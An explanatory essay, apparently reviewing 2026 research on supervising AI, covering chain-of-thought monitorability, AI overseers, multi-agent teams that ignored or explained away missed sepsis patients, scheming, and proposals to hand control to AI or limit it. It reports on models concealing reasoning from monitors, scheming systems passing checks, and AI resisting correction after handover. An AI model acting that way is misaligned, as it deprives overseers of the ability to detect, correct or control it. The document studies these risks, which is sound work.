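The evidence on fault-finding is fairly good. In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did, and AI critics already find most of the errors researchers plant in scientific papers. Some recent models rarely cheat, which is also welcome, but this doesn't show that overseers would catch the cheating that remains.

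The prospects for supervising AI by reading its reasoning worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide a plan there. But in September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

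By November, OpenAI expected monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes increased how much models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI cautions that both signs are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour.

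The first trend is particularly hard to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after its basic training, the more it can later accomplish without writing out its reasoning. Developers try to improve that prediction because it makes models more capable in general, so ordinary progress would weaken this form of supervision even if developers never trained a model to hide anything.

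Tests can also lag behind models' abilities. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to conceal things through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this damage.

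This is the best recent evidence that developers can deliberately keep reasoning readable, but it does not yet show that they can improve readability faster than ordinary progress erodes it. Reasoning can also predict an answer well without revealing why the model preferred it. For instance, a plan to pay the false cement supplier would strongly predict the payment even if it never mentioned the changed account number.

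Supervisors need assistants they can trust, but the most capable assistant is usually the newest, so people have had the least time to test it. If the building firm uses last year's model to check this year's agent, the assistant has a longer record but the gap is wider. If it uses this year's model, the gap closes, but the assistant may have the same undiscovered faults as the agent, especially if both come from the same company.

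## What could take the place of supervision by people?

Once the building firm relies on an AI assistant to check its agent, people no longer do most of the supervising. The firm could stop there, with the director setting goals and AI overseers doing the checking, or it could go further and let AI make the decisions. Other proposals would keep people in charge, either by preventing AI from getting too far ahead of them or by helping them keep up.

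### AI overseers that work for people

Under this arrangement, the director would decide what the agents should achieve, what they must never do and how much risk the firm accepts. AI overseers would check every payment, and she would review the overall results. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which blocked most of the dangerous commands that people approved, is an early example of such an overseer.

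In the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a reader thought many competing AI systems could restrain each other much as a company's employees do. The reader observed that shareholders spend little time watching the staff, who could destroy the company if they all decided to. Incentives, rival interests, and checks and balances make this very unlikely.

The comparison works only if a group of AI agents is about as careful as its members. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual AI Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but kept less closely to the values that developers had trained into them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

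In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

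In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on different work.

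Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. An AI model labelled these behaviours from transcripts after being told each run's result, which may have biased the labels. In the news task, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

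The researchers tried giving the agents a group chat, having them review each other's work, asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. None of these reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This made most teams about as careful as a single agent, though one model's teams still fell 8 points short on the news task.

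The building firm might have separate agents to read invoices, match orders, update supplier records and send money. Each could do its own job correctly while a thief's account number passed through all four. These results suggest giving one agent the responsibility and power to stop false payments before adding reviewers at every step. They also suggest that the director could decide in advance which goals matter more when they conflict, which she can do without checking payments herself. The sepsis agents had to weigh money against lives because nobody had told them which mattered more.

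The experiments used only Claude models, and no agent was trying to cause harm. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its teammates may share their blind spots. Longer chains of overseers can also fail in the ways that Engels and colleagues calculated.

AI overseers do well on upkeep because they don't get bored. They also do fairly well on incentive, since a competitor gains little by dropping a fast, cheap check. They are weak on competence, because if all the director's figures come from the systems she is judging, she can't tell good oversight from bad. She needs some independent evidence, such as bank statements, and staff who can still interpret it.

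### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. He distinguishes two kinds of handover. People hand over *trust* when AI systems could do them serious harm if they tried. They hand over *decisions* when AI systems make the choices in practice, even if a person still approves them. For example, a child king may have the final word on whether his kingdom goes to war, while his vizier makes the decision in practice.

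Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions too late, after human approval has become mostly a delay. In between, AI systems would be able to take over, but people wouldn't yet get the full benefit of their abilities. People could still have good reasons to keep making the decisions, just as a charity's board might reject an honest candidate for chief executive because she would take the charity in a direction it doesn't want.

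The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a detailed case for handing over both. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to rely on AI will become uncompetitive, and that people will eventually be unable to contain a sufficiently capable system that turns against them. People should therefore hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, at about the level of top human experts. Such systems are easier to check than later ones and less likely to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. They might also run more than 30 times faster than people, so they could do two and a half years' worth of human thinking in one month.

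AI systems would make their successors safe, and the successors would do the same for the next generation. Each generation could be more trustworthy than the last if the first systems are trustworthy and wise enough, but otherwise their faults could grow. People would still make the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AI systems would continue to accept correction from some human group.

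The essay puts the chance that a successful start leads to a safe outcome at perhaps 90 percent or better, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. That estimate excludes the risk of failing to make a good start, and the essay warns that a rushed handover "poses huge risks".

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to systems that have been aligned and thoroughly tested, and whose values change as they reflect on moral questions. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that such systems would have to infer what people value from their judgements, then find some consensus among people who disagree. Testing is also harder if a system's values can change, because the tests cover only the values it had at the time.

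### The last check before handover

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a September 2025 talk that handover is hard to test because a system has to behave well the first time it could actually take power from people, and developers can't safely rehearse that situation. They have to rely on tests in which a takeover would fail. If the building firm limits its agent to $1,000 a day, the agent's honesty under that limit is only weak evidence of what it would do with access to the whole account.

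Suppose one system in ten that reaches this stage is scheming, and that honest systems always pass the developers' checks. The chance that a system which passes is scheming depends on how many schemers the checks catch:

| Schemers that the checks catch | Chance that a system which passes is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If schemers behave perfectly in every test, the chance that a system is a schemer stays at 10 percent even after it passes a thousand tests. Developers could estimate the first column by deliberately building systems with hidden goals and counting how many they catch, just as the firm plants false invoices. But schemers that arise by accident may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

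Before handover, a developer who discovers that an AI is scheming can retrain or discard it. Afterwards, the AI may be able to prevent that, so people might be unable to correct a mistake in the last check. That check therefore matters more than any earlier one, and it has to work on the most capable system people have ever tried to judge.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two ways to build the evidence. People can evaluate a system's output, with AI assistance if necessary. They can also evaluate the system itself, studying its behaviour and internals to learn whether good work on tasks they can check will carry over to tasks they can't.

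Some safety research is fairly easy to evaluate because an experiment or a proof can show whether it is right. Other research is more like philosophy, where people can only think hard about the arguments and have been much less successful at reaching agreement. Carlsmith would automate the easier kind first and use it to develop better tests for the rest. This doesn't require an immediate handover, because AI systems could do research at the level of top experts while people evaluated it and stepped in when they found a problem.

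*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, raises an objection that applies even if no system is scheming. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, so honest research agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. For example, 50 reports in favour of handover might all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Tests for scheming wouldn't reveal the mistake, and people might find 50 reports more persuasive than one.

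A convincing case for handover would need several kinds of evidence that don't share a weakness. Developers could combine checks they had kept out of training, evidence from the system's internal workings, and a long trial on work they could still reverse. People who hadn't built the system and wouldn't profit from its release should judge the result.

Judged by the three conditions, handover requires the most competence from human supervisors at the last check and little afterwards. People would not have to stay alert or keep up their skills for decades, but each generation of AI would have to pass on its good behaviour to the next. Companies have strong incentives to hand over, which makes the arrangement hard to reverse and could lead a company to hand over before it has finished checking.

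### Limiting what AI can do

If AI stopped becoming more capable, its supervisors wouldn't fall further behind. The strictest proposals would allow powerful tools but permanently ban systems that are at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Others would only delay such systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications, and the restrictions would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

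AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar deal year by year. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, summarises the idea as arms control. Each country could take the time it needs to make its systems safe without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

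Inspectors could verify part of such a deal by tracking the specialised chips that train AI. A few companies make these chips, and most of them sit in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the scenario's writers that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

That would still leave about one chip in 67 unaccounted for. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, after six years the hidden chips could do about as much as all the world's chips can do today. A limit on chips would therefore last only if the discovery of better methods also slowed. The scenario includes measures to slow it, but ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

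To control these ideas, one reader of *AI 2040* proposed criminal penalties for sharing advanced research. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would happen if both governments learned of a very efficient method. Each could then run superintelligent systems in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't doing so. A court could make cheating unprofitable for the two firms in the earlier game, but no court could reliably do that for a superpower.

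A limit on AI makes the competence condition easier to meet because people can study the same systems for years. The limit isn't enough by itself, since most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands from an existing system. It wouldn't help with upkeep, because people would still get bored watching reliable machines. The incentive condition is the hardest to meet, because the more the agreement held back, the greater the reward would be for secretly breaking it.

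### Making people more capable

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, AI researchers at Meta, propose making people more capable alongside AI. They object to the goal of building AI that improves itself without human help, and want developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. Developers would create tests for this skill and improve it as they have improved AI's coding. Each round of research would produce better AI and researchers who understand it better.

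They argue that this would be faster than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could influence the direction of the research at every stage. The researchers would also keep using their skills, which helps maintain them. The form of collaboration matters, because the engineers who got answers from AI learned less.

The proposal is a position paper and has no experiment comparing the two approaches. Weston and Foerster expect AI to "outpace us in more and more dimensions" and think successful co-improvement will end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that people will always be a "necessary" part of decision-making. A researcher who helped build such a system would understand it better than an outsider, but might still be unable to check its work.

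Human supervisors could fall behind even if they improve quickly. Suppose an agent's output doubles every year, while better tools let its supervisor review 20 percent more each year. After five years, the
share of the output she can review would be about a thirteenth of what it is now. Teams of people and AI could also lose their advantage over AI alone, as they did in chess. A company would then have a financial reason to take people off the team.

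Changing human biology would take even longer. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader wanted to use the time gained by a long pause to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo thought raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. A smaller group of people might be enhanced sooner, but they could use their abilities to build superintelligence faster.

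Copying human brains into computers might be quicker. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes an estimate, made with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years with powerful AI and an effort costing up to trillions of dollars. The copies could work at the speed of AI while keeping human values. This could keep human minds in charge, though the copies might need supervisors too.

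### Supervision as a temporary stage

Many supporters of handover see human supervision as a temporary stage, meant to keep early systems safe while people use them to prepare for what comes next. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have in effect admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes how a responsible company that is between one and 12 months ahead of its rivals might hand the management of AI development over to AI. The company would keep developing AI until its systems were capable enough to do this work. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy before handing over. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, because it would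 have so little time and money for safety.

They expect most companies to do worse. A company would keep improving its systems until its staff were too slow to follow what was happening, and would then have handed over control without choosing when or checking whether it was ready. This is the best argument for treating supervision as temporary, because a company that promises permanent supervision may not prepare for the day when its supervisors can no longer keep up.

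The opposing view is that people should never hand over control, because they couldn't undo a mistake. Even people who accept that a handover may be necessary share part of this concern. One reader of Kokotajlo's post thought it could be wise to hand over trust while there was still a serious chance that the systems were scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. Kokotajlo granted this but urged the reader to "hold the line" and not to treat handing trust to untrustworthy AI as reasonable just because it will probably happen. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* warns that a developer who simply asks a powerful system to solve alignment could irreversibly give a lot of power to a misaligned AI.

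Some handovers can be reversed, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. The building firm could let AI run all its payments and still reverse the decision if it kept a competitor's agent available and someone on staff who could trace a payment. It could lose that ability if it stopped paying for either one. A country that handed its army and power grid to AI would have far fewer ways to regain control.

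If a handover is irreversible, it needs much stronger evidence, and waiting becomes more valuable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its system is untrustworthy, and that another year of work would reduce this to 2 percent. Waiting is safer unless the extra year adds more than about eight percentage points of risk from other sources, such as a rival's less careful system. An enforceable agreement to slow down would reduce the danger of waiting, so people who want to limit AI and people who want an eventual handover both have reason to support it.

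Refusing forever to hand over control also carries risks. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that people can't be trusted indefinitely with ever more destructive weapons. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war or engineered pandemic were 0.2 percent a year, it would add up to about 45 percent over 300 years. Better human institutions might lower that risk without a handover, and someone who believes that people have a right to govern themselves may accept some of it anyway. But the irreversibility of a handover isn't enough reason to refuse one, because a catastrophe under human control could be irreversible too.

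### How much time there is

The AI Futures Project shortened its AI timelines several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The next update shortened the project's timelines slightly.

A much larger change came in November with the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its unanimous forecast is now that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

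The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions.

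The two groups were partly answering different questions. AI could replace AI researchers years before it surpassed good lawyers, teachers and managers, and a single difficult occupation would delay the panel's milestone. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least roughly comparable to that milestone, so the groups still disagree by around 20 years. The panel answered in April and May, before the matrix multiplication proof and other advances that autumn, and its members might give earlier dates now. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed so much in one year that its new dates are uncertain too.

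If the panel is right, there is time for governments to negotiate inspections and for researchers to find out whether people and AI improve together. If the AI Futures Project is right, neither brain emulation nor a new generation of trained supervisors will be ready in time, and developers will have to rely on AI overseers, an emergency slowdown or a rushed handover. A developer that plans for 2047 but needs its last check in 2027 may have to hand over without it, while preparing for 2027 would only mean spending some money early if the check isn't needed until 2047.
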